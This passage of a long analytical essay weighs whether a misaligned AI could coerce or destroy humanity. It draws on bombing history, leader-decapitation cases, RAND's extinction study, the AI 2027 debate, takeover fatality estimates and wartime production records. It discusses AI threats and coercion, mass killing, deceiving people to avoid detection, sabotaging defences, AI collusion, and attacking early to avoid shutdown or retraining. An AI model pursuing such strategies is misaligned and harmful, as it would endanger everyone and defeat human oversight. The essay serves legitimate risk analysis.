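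Raids on cities had little effect on German production before the autumn of 1944. Arms output tripled after early 1942, and factories in bombed cities usually recovered within weeks. Attacks on single industries also disappointed the Allies. In August 1943 American bombers hit Schweinfurt, which made about half of Germany's ball bearings, and output there fell to 35 per cent of its earlier level. The Germans used up stocks, redesigned equipment and dispersed the factories, and the Survey found no measurable effect on essential war production.

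Attacks on fuel and transport did far more damage. Monthly output from Germany's synthetic oil plants fell from 316,000 tons to 17,000 between spring and September 1944. In early 1945, 1,200 German tanks massed on the Vistula ran out of fuel, and Soviet troops overran them. Weekly freight-car loadings dropped from about 900,000 in August 1944 to 214,000 in early March 1945, which cut off the coal that powered the economy.

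Even these attacks worked only because the bombers kept returning. They hit Leuna, the largest synthetic oil plant, 22 times in a year. Its workers kept restarting it, sometimes within days, but it averaged 9 per cent of capacity over that period. An AI that had captured only enough missiles for one large salvo could not repeat its attacks.

The Survey's evidence on morale comes partly from interviews with Germans after their defeat, when they had good reason to tell Americans they had wanted peace. Its evidence on production is stronger, but the Survey could not fully separate the effects of bombing from those of the ground war in the final months because the two overlapped so much.

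### Comparing many campaigns

In *Bombing to Win* (1996), the political scientist Robert Pape examines 40 attempts at coercion from the First World War to 1991. He argues that air power succeeds when it defeats the enemy's military strategy ("denial"), not when it attacks the economy or the people ("punishment") or the leaders ("decapitation", which means killing them or cutting them off from their forces). He also considers "risk", which means raising the damage step by step.

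Critics quoted in War on the Rocks find these categories too mechanistic, and *Bombing to Win Pape's Denial in the Nuclear Age* objects that Pape judged air operations separately from the rest of a war. One raid can also serve several purposes, since bombing a railway both stops troops and leaves civilians without heat. Attackers may also turn to punishment after denial has failed, in which case punishment's poor record partly reflects harder opponents.

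Horowitz and Reiter (2001), in *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?*, tested similar ideas statistically on all the attempts at air coercion they could identify between 1917 and 1999. Of the 53 attempts, 19 (36 per cent) succeeded, according to a passage quoted in The Dish's *How Effective Is Air Power?* (2013). Coercion worked more often when the target's armed forces were vulnerable. The vulnerability of its civilians made no detectable difference, though a study of only 53 cases could easily have missed a modest effect. Success was less likely when the attacker demanded a change of leadership, and an AI that wanted to rule would be demanding at least that much.

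Samples like these can also miss threats that worked before any bomb fell. In March 1939, Hermann Göring threatened to bomb Prague, and the Czechoslovak president, Emil Hácha, accepted German occupation within hours. In May 1940, the Dutch army surrendered after the Germans bombed Rotterdam and threatened Utrecht. Both countries also had little hope of stopping the German ground forces they faced, so the bombers were probably not the only reason they gave in.

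The clearest causal evidence comes from Vietnam, where American planners used a computer algorithm to score each village's security. The algorithm rounded the scores to letter grades, and villages with worse grades received more bombs. Two villages with almost identical scores could therefore receive different grades and different amounts of bombing. *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2018) compared such villages and found that bombing increased the communist insurgency's military and political activity, weakened local government and reduced civic engagement outside the communist movement.

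That design largely rules out the explanation that the Americans bombed villages already turning against them. But it measures the effect on villages near the thresholds, not whether bombing can make a national government surrender. The villagers also could not reliably have stopped the bombs by yielding, so the study is better evidence about indiscriminate destruction than about threats with clear terms.

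### Japan in 1945 and Serbia in 1999

Japan is the strongest case for coercion by bombing because it surrendered before any enemy had invaded its main islands. But its government kept fighting through the firebombing of more than 60 cities, including a raid on Tokyo in March 1945 that killed some 80,000 to 100,000 people in one night. It surrendered only after four days in August in which the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with atomic bombs and the Soviet Union declared war and invaded Manchuria.

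Historians disagree about what did most to make Japan surrender in 1945. Sadao Asada and Richard Frank give the greatest weight to the atomic bombs. Tsuyoshi Hasegawa gives more to the Soviet attack, because Japan's leaders had hoped that Moscow would broker a milder peace. Robert Pape argues that the blockade and the Soviet advance had made Japan's plan to defend the home islands hopeless, which he calls denial. Emperor Hirohito cited a "cruel bomb" in his broadcast to the public, but two days later he gave his soldiers the Soviet entry into the war as the reason and did not mention the bomb.

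The Survey's *Summary Report* on the Pacific war says that it does not try to apportion credit for the victory, but it concludes that Japan would probably have surrendered before November 1945 even without the atomic bombs, the Soviet entry or an invasion. The historian Barton Bernstein later found little support for this claim in the Survey's own interviews. The atomic bombs and the Soviet entry came so close together that historians may never be able to separate their effects.

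Serbia yielded to a much smaller campaign. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to make President Slobodan Milošević withdraw his forces from the province of Kosovo. In May the bombing cut off electricity to about 70 per cent of Serbia. NATO lost no soldiers in combat. Stephen Hosmer of RAND concluded that Milošević gave in largely because he feared much heavier bombing. But Russia had also stopped backing him, NATO was discussing a ground invasion, and the final terms it offered were milder than those he had rejected before the war.

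The winners also obtained different concessions. Serbia gave up control of one province, and Milošević stayed in office for another year. Japan gave up its sovereignty but kept its emperor, and millions of soldiers laid down their weapons on his orders. If the United States had insisted on removing him, the surrender might have come later or been harder to enforce.

### Ukraine's power system

The Survey thought the Allies had missed an opportunity by not attacking Germany's power stations. Russia has since made Ukraine's electricity system a main target. By February 2026 it had struck the system 5,796 times, according to UA.News' *Russia has carried out nearly 5,800 attacks on Ukraine's power grid*. At the worst point of the winter, conventional power stations could supply only 10.5 to 12 gigawatts against an estimated peak demand of 18. According to an assessment cited in Fakti.bg's *Russian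 strikes hit Ukraine's energy system* (2026), the attacks had damaged or destroyed about 80 per cent of generating capacity. Outlook India's *Russia's Target Is More Than Electricity*, citing United Nations findings, reports that hundreds of thousands of people went without heat for weeks while temperatures fell below minus 20°C.

Russia renewed the campaign in late September 2026. On 3 November it hit energy sites in ten regions and stopped generation at three thermal power plants, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia unleashes biggest mass attack on Ukraine's energy this year* (2026). Russia now mainly targets substations, which connect power stations to cities. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in November that Ukraine was generating more electricity than it used but could not deliver enough to Kyiv and several other regions.

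Repair crews have kept Ukraine's power system running. DTEK, the country's largest private energy company, restored power to nearly 8 million households in November, a monthly record, according to UA.News' *DTEK Set a Record* (2026). That figure also reflects the extent of the damage, and some equipment has needed dozens of repairs.

The Kyiv International Institute of Sociology regularly asks Ukrainians how long they are willing to endure the war. The share who answered "as long as necessary" fell from 65 per cent in January 2026 to 48 per cent in April, then recovered to 61 per cent by the summer (*45% of Ukrainians believe war will continue in 2027*, 2026). In October, after the attacks had resumed, it was 62 per cent, and the pollsters saw no sign of demoralization (*56% of Ukrainians do not expect war to end before second half*, 2026). In another of the institute's polls, 76 per cent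 said Ukraine should keep fighting even without electricity and heating (*63 per cent of Ukrainians are prepared to resist and endure war*).

The fall early in the year is weak evidence for the theory of punishment. Although it began in the coldest months, willingness to endure the war was lowest in April, as the cold was ending, and according to UNN's *Every second Ukrainian is ready to endure the war* (2026), the pollsters attributed the February drop to disappointment over peace talks. In January only 5 per cent of adults blamed electricity or heating for their unwillingness to go on indefinitely, and willingness was highest in Kyiv, at 72 per cent, according to Dagens' *Hope fades as only 21% of Ukrainians expect war to end* (2026).

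Each poll reached only about 1,000 people by telephone and left out those who had moved abroad, who may be less willing to endure the war. Some respondents may hide their doubts in wartime. Even so, the campaign has disabled much of Ukraine's power supply without producing a majority for surrender. But Ukraine had help that many victims would lack, including electricity imports and weapons from its neighbours. The winter of 2026–27 could also be worse than the last one.

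### Removing the leaders

An attacker might instead seize or kill a few leaders and make their successors obey. In January 2026 American special forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him to New York. His vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over the same day and soon chaired a meeting of ministers and senior officials (Torres, *Who is Delcy Rodríguez, Venezuela's leader after Maduro's capture?*, 2026). President Donald Trump warned that she would fare worse than Maduro if she did not do the right thing (WTOP News, *Delcy Rodríguez asume formalmente como presidenta encargada*, 2026).

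The threat appears to have worked. A source close to the government told Reuters that Rodríguez knew she could not survive without American consent (*Venezuela's new leader, facing internal division, moves to tighten her grip*), and she began meeting American demands on oil. Six months later, Runrun.es' *A seis meses de la extracción* (2026) described her government as under tutelage. Yet she made more than 50 senior appointments in that time, and Maduro's movement kept control of the ministries, the courts and the army. Occupying Venezuela would have taken 560,000 troops, at 20 for every 1,000 of its about 28 million people.

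Iran's rulers did not become clients of the countries that attacked them. American and Israeli strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February 2026, and a clerical assembly chose his son Mojtaba eight days later, according to ABP Live's *Who Controls Iran After Khamenei?* (2026). Mojtaba has not appeared in public since. Hindustan Times' *Iran is functioning without a supreme leader* reports that six generals and officials now dominate decisions, while Azizi (2026) argues in *Tehran Games* that Mojtaba is consolidating power. Either way, insiders still run the state. In November Iran's president still described relations with the United States as "neither war nor peace", according to Outlook India's *Who Runs Iran As Mojtaba Khamenei Continues To Rule From The Shadows?*. Yemen's Houthi movement also replaced its prime minister within days after Israel killed him in August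 2025.

Venezuela is the more useful precedent for an AI because the raid left someone in office who could deliver what the attacker wanted and who gained by doing so. An AI could personally threaten many leaders at once and offer each the chance to stay in office. But Rodríguez had to hand over oil revenue and policy, which is less than her country's whole future. A single case less than a year old also can't show how long such obedience lasts.

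### Threats from an AI

Past victims of bombing could usually count on outside help. An AI that attacked many countries at once could cut off that help, since nobody would have spare transformers or electricity to send. But it would need a lot of weapons. By February 2026, Russia had made one strike for every 5,500 people in government-held Ukraine, assuming a population of about 32 million. The same intensity worldwide would take about 1.5 million strikes. Cyberattacks might replace some of these, but the AI would have to spare the grids that powered its own servers.

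Victims would also have less reason to hold out against an AI, because it would not tire of the war as human attackers often do. The victims could still hope that it would run out of missiles.

The greater difficulty is that a threat works only if people expect better treatment when they yield. Suppose people value freedom at 1, life under the AI at v and death at 0. If they resist, they win with probability w and otherwise die. If they yield, the AI spares them with probability q. They do better by yielding if

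q × v > w.

If life under the AI is worth half as much as freedom and resistance has a 10 per cent chance of success, people should yield only if they think the AI is more than 20 per cent likely to spare them. Those who expect it to kill everyone once robots can do human work would fight. If resistance has only a 1 per cent chance of success, the threshold falls to 2 per cent. The stronger the AI is, the less people would need to trust it before yielding.

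An AI could build some trust by treating the first people to surrender well, or by making a series of small demands, none of which seemed worth dying over. It would also have to convince people that it would carry out its threats. While it depended on human workers, they might reasonably doubt that it would destroy the cities that kept it running. It could avoid that problem by threatening places it did not need.

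After a surrender, somebody has to check that people are doing what they promised. More than 350,000 American troops were in Japan by the end of 1945. NATO planned a force of about 50,000 for Kosovo, or 25 troops for every 1,000 of its roughly 2 million people. Iraq promised to give up its banned weapons after the 1991 Gulf War, but UN inspectors worked there for four years before it admitted making biological weapons.

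An AI could check compliance with some demands more easily than others. If it ordered people to keep its data centres running, it would know at once if the power failed. If it ordered them not to build weapons or plan an attack on those data centres, it would have to watch workshops, laboratories and private meetings all over the world. It could do some of this through satellites and phones, but it would need human or robotic inspectors to enter buildings it could not monitor remotely. Without inspectors, it might punish people who had obeyed, which would give everyone else less reason to obey.

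## Catastrophe models and expert assessments: mass killing in place of conquest

An occupier needs guards and inspectors only where people are still alive. An AI that had no use for human workers or subjects might kill most or all people, and it would then not need to police cities or check whether people kept their promises.

Such an AI could have any of three aims, and the number of deaths needed differs enormously between them.

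| Aim | Deaths needed | What keeps the AI running afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Deter people from interfering | Perhaps none, if they believe the threat | Human workers |
| Destroy organized resistance | Probably more than half the population, if killing is the only means | Machines, plus any survivors the AI can control |
| Cause human extinction | All but a few thousand people at most, and then those too | Machines alone |

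The figure of one half is a guess based on past epidemics. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people in about five years, but kings kept collecting taxes and fighting wars. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) puts the toll of the 1918 influenza at 1 to 5 per cent of the world's population, and the armies of the First World War fought on through it. A disaster that killed as many people in weeks as the Black Death did in years would do more damage, because nobody would have time to train replacements for the dead.

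Public estimates of the danger often mix these outcomes. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some people in the industry use "p(doom)" to mean the chance of extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilization or a loss of control. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to extinction "or an equivalently bad outcome", depending on how the question was worded. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that a case for extinction must show both that an AI could cause a terrible disaster and that efforts to stop the disaster, survive it and recover from it would all fail, because people live in many different places and can adapt.

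### RAND's attempt to find an extinction scenario

Michael Vermeer and his RAND colleagues Lathrop and Moon tried to make that case in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then looked for one that would prove them wrong. They asked only whether an AI could succeed, and left aside whether it would try. Vermeer summarizes the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

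They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, they would be too few to hit everyone or contaminate all the farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs.

They could not rule out extinction by engineered disease. The number of survivors is the population multiplied by the share who live, so a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave

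8.2 billion × 0.0001 = 820,000.

Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. Killing 99.9999 per cent of humanity would still leave 8,200 people. They would more likely be in groups that had isolated themselves than scattered evenly, and the AI would have to reach each group separately. If they were spread evenly over the land outside Antarctica, there would be one person for about every 16,000 square kilometres, and they might never meet.

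The third threat was deliberately overheating the planet with greenhouse gases far more potent than carbon dioxide. RAND's researchers considered this a true extinction threat and a possible refutation of their hypothesis, but according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), they also found it unclear how AI would be instrumental in it. The AI would need industrial-scale chemical production and would have to hide its purpose from everyone involved.

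In all three scenarios extinction would have to be deliberate, and the AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping and to avoid detection
- the ability to keep operating without human maintainers.

RAND's researchers concluded that an AI would need all four to succeed. The last two resemble premises of the logistics argument because they concern acquiring physical power unnoticed and sustaining it without people.

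The study covers only three threats, and a superintelligence might find a fourth, as Yudkowsky and Soares would say. It also examines them mainly one at a time. It acknowledges that a capable attacker might combine methods so that no single one had to kill everyone, and that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

### Control first, extinction later

Critics who work on existential risk object that the RAND study assesses whether an AI could kill everyone, when it should assess whether one could take control. Attackers seldom take power by killing all their future subjects. The critics cite the Netherlands, a country of 9 million that surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. That is roughly one death for every 8,000 inhabitants, or about a million deaths at the same rate worldwide. Once an AI had control, it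 could cause extinction by any means and take centuries to do so. It might order some people to kill others, as human regimes have done with simple weapons.

The critics are right that a low risk of sudden extinction does not imply a low risk of takeover. But their reply assumes the AI has already gained control and can keep it, which the logistics argument disputes. The Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in their country. An AI that drove humanity extinct over centuries would have to keep control of people the whole time, and they would have strong reason to rebel once they understood what was happening.

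### Famine and recovery

Mass killing could destroy most governments even if it fell far short of extinction. In a nuclear winter, soot from burning cities blocks sunlight for years, causing crops to fail. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite an estimate by Xia and colleagues (2022) that more than 5 billion people could die after a war between the United States and Russia, and more than 2 billion after one between India and Pakistan.

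Xia's team fed simulated changes in climate into models of crops and fisheries. In the largest war they modelled, 4,400 warheads kill 360 million people directly and put 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. Crop production falls by about 90 per cent within three or four years. By the end of the second year, about 5.3 billion of the 6.7 billion people in the model have no food. The researchers assumed that countries stop trading food, and they left out adaptations such as greenhouses and hardier crops.

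Other researchers have studied those adaptations. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* describes diets based on foods people could still produce after the same amount of soot, and *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* examines how New Zealand could feed itself without any trade. But both approaches depend on people organizing production quickly during a catastrophe.

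Researchers also dispute the amount of soot. Reisner and colleagues predict much less of it and a milder famine. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review commissioned by the US Congress, finds that the uncertainty is greatest about fires, their emissions and how people would respond, and that it builds up with each step of the calculation. The figure of 5 billion is therefore one possible result of a very large war rather than a forecast.

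A nuclear winter would be a very poor weapon for an AI that still needed human industry. In the largest war Xia modelled, the food available in the United States, China and Russia falls by more than 98 per cent, and two of those countries have much of the world's computing hardware. Australia and New Zealand do best. The AI would starve its own technicians and reduce the output of its solar panels, while organized governments would survive in countries it had little reason to attack.

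Whether the survivors could recover is harder to study because no global collapse has ever happened. In a 2020 essay, Luisa Rodriguez considered catastrophes that killed 50, 90 and 99.99 per cent of people. She judged direct extinction exceedingly unlikely in the mildest case and still fairly unlikely in the worst, which left about 800,000 survivors. Survivors would inherit stores of food, fuel and tools meant for billions. However, she assumed the disaster would end. People hunted by drones could not safely light fires or plant visible fields, so they would recover much more slowly, if at all.

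### The ending of AI 2027 and a reply from Buterin

In one ending of *AI 2027*, the leading American and Chinese AIs merge their aims in a single system called Consensus-1, which people trust to build a robot economy. For about three months it spreads factories and solar panels around people. In mid-2030, when people have become an obstacle, it kills nearly all of them with biological weapons and the survivors with drones. It attacks only after it has all four capabilities RAND identifies, including machines that can maintain it.

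Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks the AI 2027 scenario gives the attacker every benefit of rapid progress and the defenders almost none. In *My response to AI 2027* (Vitalik Buterin, 2025), he notes that medicine in the scenario can cure cancer and even ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with air filters and sensors that detect new diseases.

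He estimates that cleaner air could cut the transmission of airborne diseases fourfold, immediate warnings to infected people threefold, and stronger immune defences by half as much again. Together that makes

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18.

An epidemic shrinks when each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. In a population with no immunity, someone with measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, typically infects 12 to 18 others, so reducing transmission eighteenfold would be just about enough to stop it.

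The estimate depends heavily on how many people have these defences. If each of the three protected only half of the population, independently of the others, transmission would fall by a factor of about 2.9 instead of 18, and measles would still spread fast. But Buterin's argument does not require perfect defences, because an AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, and a good chance that its attack would partly fail could deter it.

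He sets three conditions. Local authorities that Consensus-1 does not control must run physical security, Consensus-1 must be unable to hack all their defences at once, and it must not dominate public information so completely that nobody bothers to prepare. He thinks people can meet the second condition because software developers with capable AIs will eventually find flaws before attackers do. The Pentagon's tests showed that many weapons fall far short of that standard.

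Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, accepts that careful preparation by a friendly AI could defeat any particular attack, but argues that no such AI would exist because power would already be too concentrated. The companies with the first superintelligent systems would have merged with their rivals or driven them out of business, and an honest AI six months behind would probably lose. The misaligned systems would also be designing the defences and could quietly leave out the ones that mattered.

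Tom Davidson, who has also written about AI-enabled coups, doubted in the same discussion that a six-month lead would be decisive, because building physical infrastructure takes years. He also suggested a test in which human experts and the AI separately list the most promising defences. If the AI kept missing good ideas the humans had found, that would be a reason to suspect it. Kokotajlo replied that employees would disagree about what such gaps meant and would never agree to act on them. Lukas Finnveden added that several misaligned superintelligences would probably cooperate against humanity if no aligned one existed, so having many AI companies may not be enough.

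Kokotajlo conceded that real events would probably be "a lot less... clean" than the scenario and might look more like a messy war, though he still thinks humanity would lose. But in a long war the AI would need ammunition, repairs and spare parts, a need that a single successful strike avoids. He and Buterin agree that slower progress would leave more time to install defences. Much of their disagreement is about whether anyone outside the leading AI's control could still build them.

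Current evidence on how far AI raises biological risk is mixed. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that advances in biology are lowering the cost and expertise that dangerous work requires. Published estimates of the chance of extinction from an engineered disease range from "extremely low" to the philosopher Toby Ord's 1 in 30 for the coming century. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI began releasing their strongest models with extra biological safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help people with little training. But in a randomized trial that summer, 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks, and about the same share finished with AI help (5 per cent) as without it (7 per cent). The trial used much weaker models than today's and did not test what AI might do for experts or for an automated laboratory.

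### How many people a takeover might kill

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, has tried to put numbers on what would happen if misaligned AIs did take over. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he guesses that there would be about a 25 per cent chance of extinction within 300 years. If humanity escaped extinction, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die on average. The total expected share of deaths is therefore

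0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51,

or about half of everyone alive.

Most of his estimated extinction risk, about 15 percentage points, comes from AIs expanding their industry after the takeover until the planet is uninhabitable. Another 5 points come from the takeover itself and 4 from AIs that actively want to kill people. He thinks the AIs would probably spare humanity during the industrial expansion because keeping people alive would require so little of them. It might delay the expansion by a month and would probably mean giving up less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach, which even an AI that cared very slightly about humans might accept.

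Greenblatt gives an 85 per cent chance that AIs would have at least this small motive and an 80 per cent chance that it would be enough, for a combined chance of 68 per cent. One commenter put the chance of any such motive at only 10 to 15 per cent. Using 15 per cent instead of 85 lowers the combined chance to 12 per cent and makes mass death the most likely outcome. Nobody can measure the motives of AIs that do not exist, so these figures are most useful for showing which assumptions matter. Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and very speculative.

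His reasoning about the takeover itself is more relevant to logistics. A very powerful AI could disarm people without killing many of them, but a weaker one might need to kill many people to have a good chance of winning, or to protect itself afterwards from opponents it could not fully control. The more rogue AIs there are, the more likely it is that at least one would gain from a pandemic. Failed takeover attempts could also kill large numbers of people. But a weaker AI needs human allies more, which gives it a reason to avoid mass killing.

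### The attacker's own supply base

A weak AI therefore has the most to gain from killing people, but it also depends most on the people who power and repair it. RAND's researchers expected that the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down" in a severe enough pandemic.

A simple calculation shows how the damage grows with the death toll. Suppose that keeping the AI's hardware running takes 100 specialized jobs, that only 20 people in the world can do each one, and that deaths are random. If a share f of the population dies, the chance that all 20 specialists in a particular job die is f^20.

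| Share of people killed | Jobs out of 100 that nobody is left to do |
|---|---|
| 50% | almost none |
| 90% | 12 |
| 99% | 82 |
| 99.99% | more than 99 |

If only 20 people had each skill, nearly every skill would survive the killing of half of humanity, but most would be lost if 99 per cent of people were killed. These numbers are invented, and many jobs have far more than 20 people who can do them. But the calculation also overstates how many skills the AI could use, because it assumes that every surviving specialist can reach their workplace, find food and get materials from other survivors, and that they are willing to work for the AI that killed their family.

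An AI would have copies of much of this knowledge and could coach survivors, so its worst shortage might be of physical labour. It could also use the machines the dead left behind. If it ran on 1 per cent of the world's computers and solar panels and shut down the rest, it would have 99 spares for every machine in use. Many spares would decay or be out of reach, but the AI might keep running for years. It would still need robots capable of fetching and installing the spares, and it would have to rebuild chip production before the usable ones ran out.

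An AI that wanted to survive would therefore do best to wait until machines could do all of this work, as Consensus-1 does. But waiting would give people more chances to switch it off, retrain it or build a rival. An AI that expected to lose control soon might attack early despite a poor chance of surviving.

An AI's dependence on people protects them only if the AI understands that dependence correctly. Cotra and Lee disagree by decades about when AI will be self-sufficient, and an AI could misjudge this too. It might kill billions of people, believing its robots could replace them, and then stop working a year later because the robots couldn't make a part it needed.

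## Production records: how fast threatened societies can arm

While an AI waits for its robots to become good enough, people can prepare too. How much they gain depends on their surge capacity, which comes most easily from idle resources. Germany rearmed cheaply in the 1930s because it could hire unemployed workers and use spare factory capacity, while the Soviet Union had little spare capacity and had to take resources from its consumers. Once a country has used up its idle resources, it needs new machine tools (the machines that cut and shape metal parts), people trained to use them, and more steel, explosives and electricity. It also needs money; Britain had to pay cash for American arms until the Lend-Lease Act of March 1941.

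None of this starts until a government decides to spend, and even then weapons follow slowly. *Geoeconomic Stress and European Defence Readiness* (2026) lists the steps in between, which include contracts, qualified suppliers, specialized labour, certification and testing. The scarcest input sets the pace, because a shell without a fuse is useless:

finished weapons = the smallest number that any one input allows.

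As with the F-35's spare parts, better planning could reveal the scarcest input but could not supply it.

### The Second World War

The economic historian Mark Harrison has compared how the great powers mobilized. The table combines American munitions output from *Resource mobilization for World War II* (Harrison, 1988), military spending from *World War II* (Harrison, 2019), and rounded official counts of aircraft and merchant ships. Deadweight tonnage is the weight a ship can carry.

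| United States | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military spending, share of GDP | 2% | 11% | 31% | 42% | 42% |
| Munitions, $ billion at 1944 prices | 1.5 | 4.5 | 20 | 38 | 42 |
| Military aircraft | 6,000 | 19,000 | 48,000 | 86,000 | 96,000 |
| Merchant ships, million deadweight tons | 0.6 | 1.1 | 8 | 19 | 16 |

In May 1940, President Franklin Roosevelt set a goal of 50,000 aircraft. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki 2023) recounts that two leading economists, Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets, estimated that the country lacked the capacity to build them. American factories built almost 50,000 in 1942 and about twice as many in 1944. The economists had badly underestimated what a rich country could produce, but mass production still took more than two years to achieve.

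Part of the delay came from poor coordination. By mid-1942, the US government had signed war contracts worth more than everything the country had produced in 1941. Army officers had warned in March 1942 that they would end up with tanks without guns and planes without bomb sights. The wartime agencies took eighteen months to settle who controlled what.

Ethan Ilzetzki used monthly records from American aircraft plants to study how they met the demand. The government sent orders to the plants it expected to do well, so simply comparing plants' orders with their productivity would confuse cause and effect. He therefore used shifts in national demand for broad types of aircraft, such as fighters or bombers, which depended on military strategy and not on any one plant. Each extra 1 per cent of demand raised a plant's productivity by about a third of 1 per cent. Productivity grew 60 to 100 per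 cent faster in plants that were already working close to their limits. They switched from building aircraft almost by hand to using production lines, contracted out more work and tried to reduce absenteeism.

However, productivity across US manufacturing fell by 3.7 per cent a year between 1941 and 1944, according to *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*. This is consistent with the gains in aircraft production if aircraft plants learned quickly while many other factories struggled with unfamiliar products. In that case, the overall surge in output would have come mainly from using more people, machines and materials.

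The Soviet Union increased its munitions output from $8.5 billion in 1941 to $11.5 billion in 1942, although Germany had overrun much of its industry. It did so partly by moving factories east by rail. The usual Soviet count is about 1,500 large factories. Harrison credits this evacuation with saving the specialized arms plants. Local managers and workers carried out much of it without waiting for permission from Moscow. But by the end of 1941 the rest of the economy was in chaos, and shortages of coal, steel, electricity and food threatened the war effort.

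Germany counted on winning before its enemies could mobilize, and its munitions output was $6 billion in both 1940 and 1941. An AI would have a similar reason to strike early if it expected people to arm faster than it could.

### Shells and drones since 2022

Recent American efforts have been much slower. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the US Army set out to raise its output of 155 mm artillery shells from 14,000 a month to 100,000 by October 2025. It reached 28,000 in 2023 and expected to reach 70,000 to 80,000 within another year, according to Shephard Media's *US Army is close to producing 80,000 155mm shells per month*. In March 2026 it was making only 36,000, according to Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026).

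The Pentagon's inspector general called metal shell bodies "the limiting factor" in US 155mm shell production (Military Times, *Manufacturing woes hamper US 155-mm ammo production*, 2026). A highly automated plant in Mesquite, Texas, which cost the Army $469 million and opened in 2024, was supposed to make 30,000 bodies a month. By March 2026 it had not made one that met the specification. To save time, the contractor had adapted machines designed for an older shell (Altman, *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts*, 2026). The three other plants were making a total of about 46,000 bodies a month, below the planned 71,000. The Army expects to be able to fill and pack 140,000 shells a month by December 2027, but it can use that capacity only if it has enough bodies.

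Other inputs are scarce too. The United States stopped making TNT in 1986 and ordered a new plant only in 2024. A contractor making a new tank round delivered 1.5 per cent of the rounds due between 2021 and 2026, according to *Production delays snag the US Army's new 120mm tank shell* (Peck, 2026).

Europe has done better with shells. In March 2023 the European Union promised Ukraine a million shells within a year, but it delivered only about half of them in that time. By June 2026, however, Europe was making more than 2 million a year, according to the EU's defence commissioner, quoted in *EU produces more than 2 million shells per year*. The head of the German arms maker Rheinmetall said in April 2026 that it had raised annual shell output from 70,000 to 1.1 million (Lrytas, *Vokietija dabar gali pagaminti daugiau šaudmenų nei JAV*, 2026). In November the company cut its plan from 1.5 million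 a year to about 1 million (Großwald, *Signal No. 199 · Rheinmetall's shell plan*, 2026), so the April figure may have been capacity, not actual output. France does not expect to raise its output from 60,000 to 150,000 a year until 2029 (Großwald, *France Orders KNDS to Raise 155mm Shell Output to 150,000 a Year*, 2026).

Ukraine's drone industry has grown much faster. By official accounts, it made a few thousand drones in 2022 and about 2 million in 2024. Independent analysts put output at roughly 4 million in 2025 and expect 5 to 6 million in 2026, according to TechRadar's *'More than any other country in the world'*. President Volodymyr Zelensky claimed in July 2026 that the country was making 10 million a year (Struck-Feshchenko, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*, 2026). The defence ministry had planned for just over 7 million that year, according to RBC-Ukraine's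 *Мільйони дронів за рік* (2026). In October, the ministry announced that it had received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025, a rise of almost 270 per cent (Kyiv Independent, *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, 2026). However, deliveries to one buyer could grow faster than total production.

Even the lowest estimates show that Ukraine greatly increased drone production while under bombardment. Small workshops can assemble simple drones from commercial parts, without the heavy forging presses that shell bodies require. But Ukraine depends on China for many of the motors, batteries and chips, and China has restricted exports of some drone parts since 2023.

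The American shell programme is a poor guide to how fast a threatened society could arm, because the United States spends about 3 per cent of its GDP on its armed forces, compared with 42 per cent in 1944, and most of its factories still make civilian goods. Even so, money, new machinery and an urgent deadline were not enough at the Mesquite plant.

### Ventilators and vaccines

The COVID-19 pandemic provides an example from outside the arms industry. A Ford car parts plant in Michigan that had never made ventilators produced 50,000 within five months, according to *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025). Ford used the simple design of a ventilator that another company already made, which removed much of the development work. This suggests that factories can switch products in months when a tested design exists and the parts are available.

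Vaccines took longer. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but regulators authorized it only in December, after large clinical trials. Manufacturers then needed most of 2021 to make enough doses for the world. A superintelligent designer could have saved only a few days of design time, though it might also have found ways to shorten the trials and improve production.

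### What three, twelve or twenty-four months are worth

The American munitions series gives a rough estimate of the value of warning time. The next table adds up output from three possible starting dates, assuming that production was even across the months of each year. Because output rose during each year, this assumption overstates production in the first three months.

| Start of the count | 3 months | 12 months | 24 months |
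|---|---|---|---|
| January 1940 | $0.4 billion | $1.5 billion | $6 billion |
| January 1941 | $1.1 billion | $4.5 billion | $24.5 billion |
| January 1942 | $5 billion | $20 billion | $58 billion |

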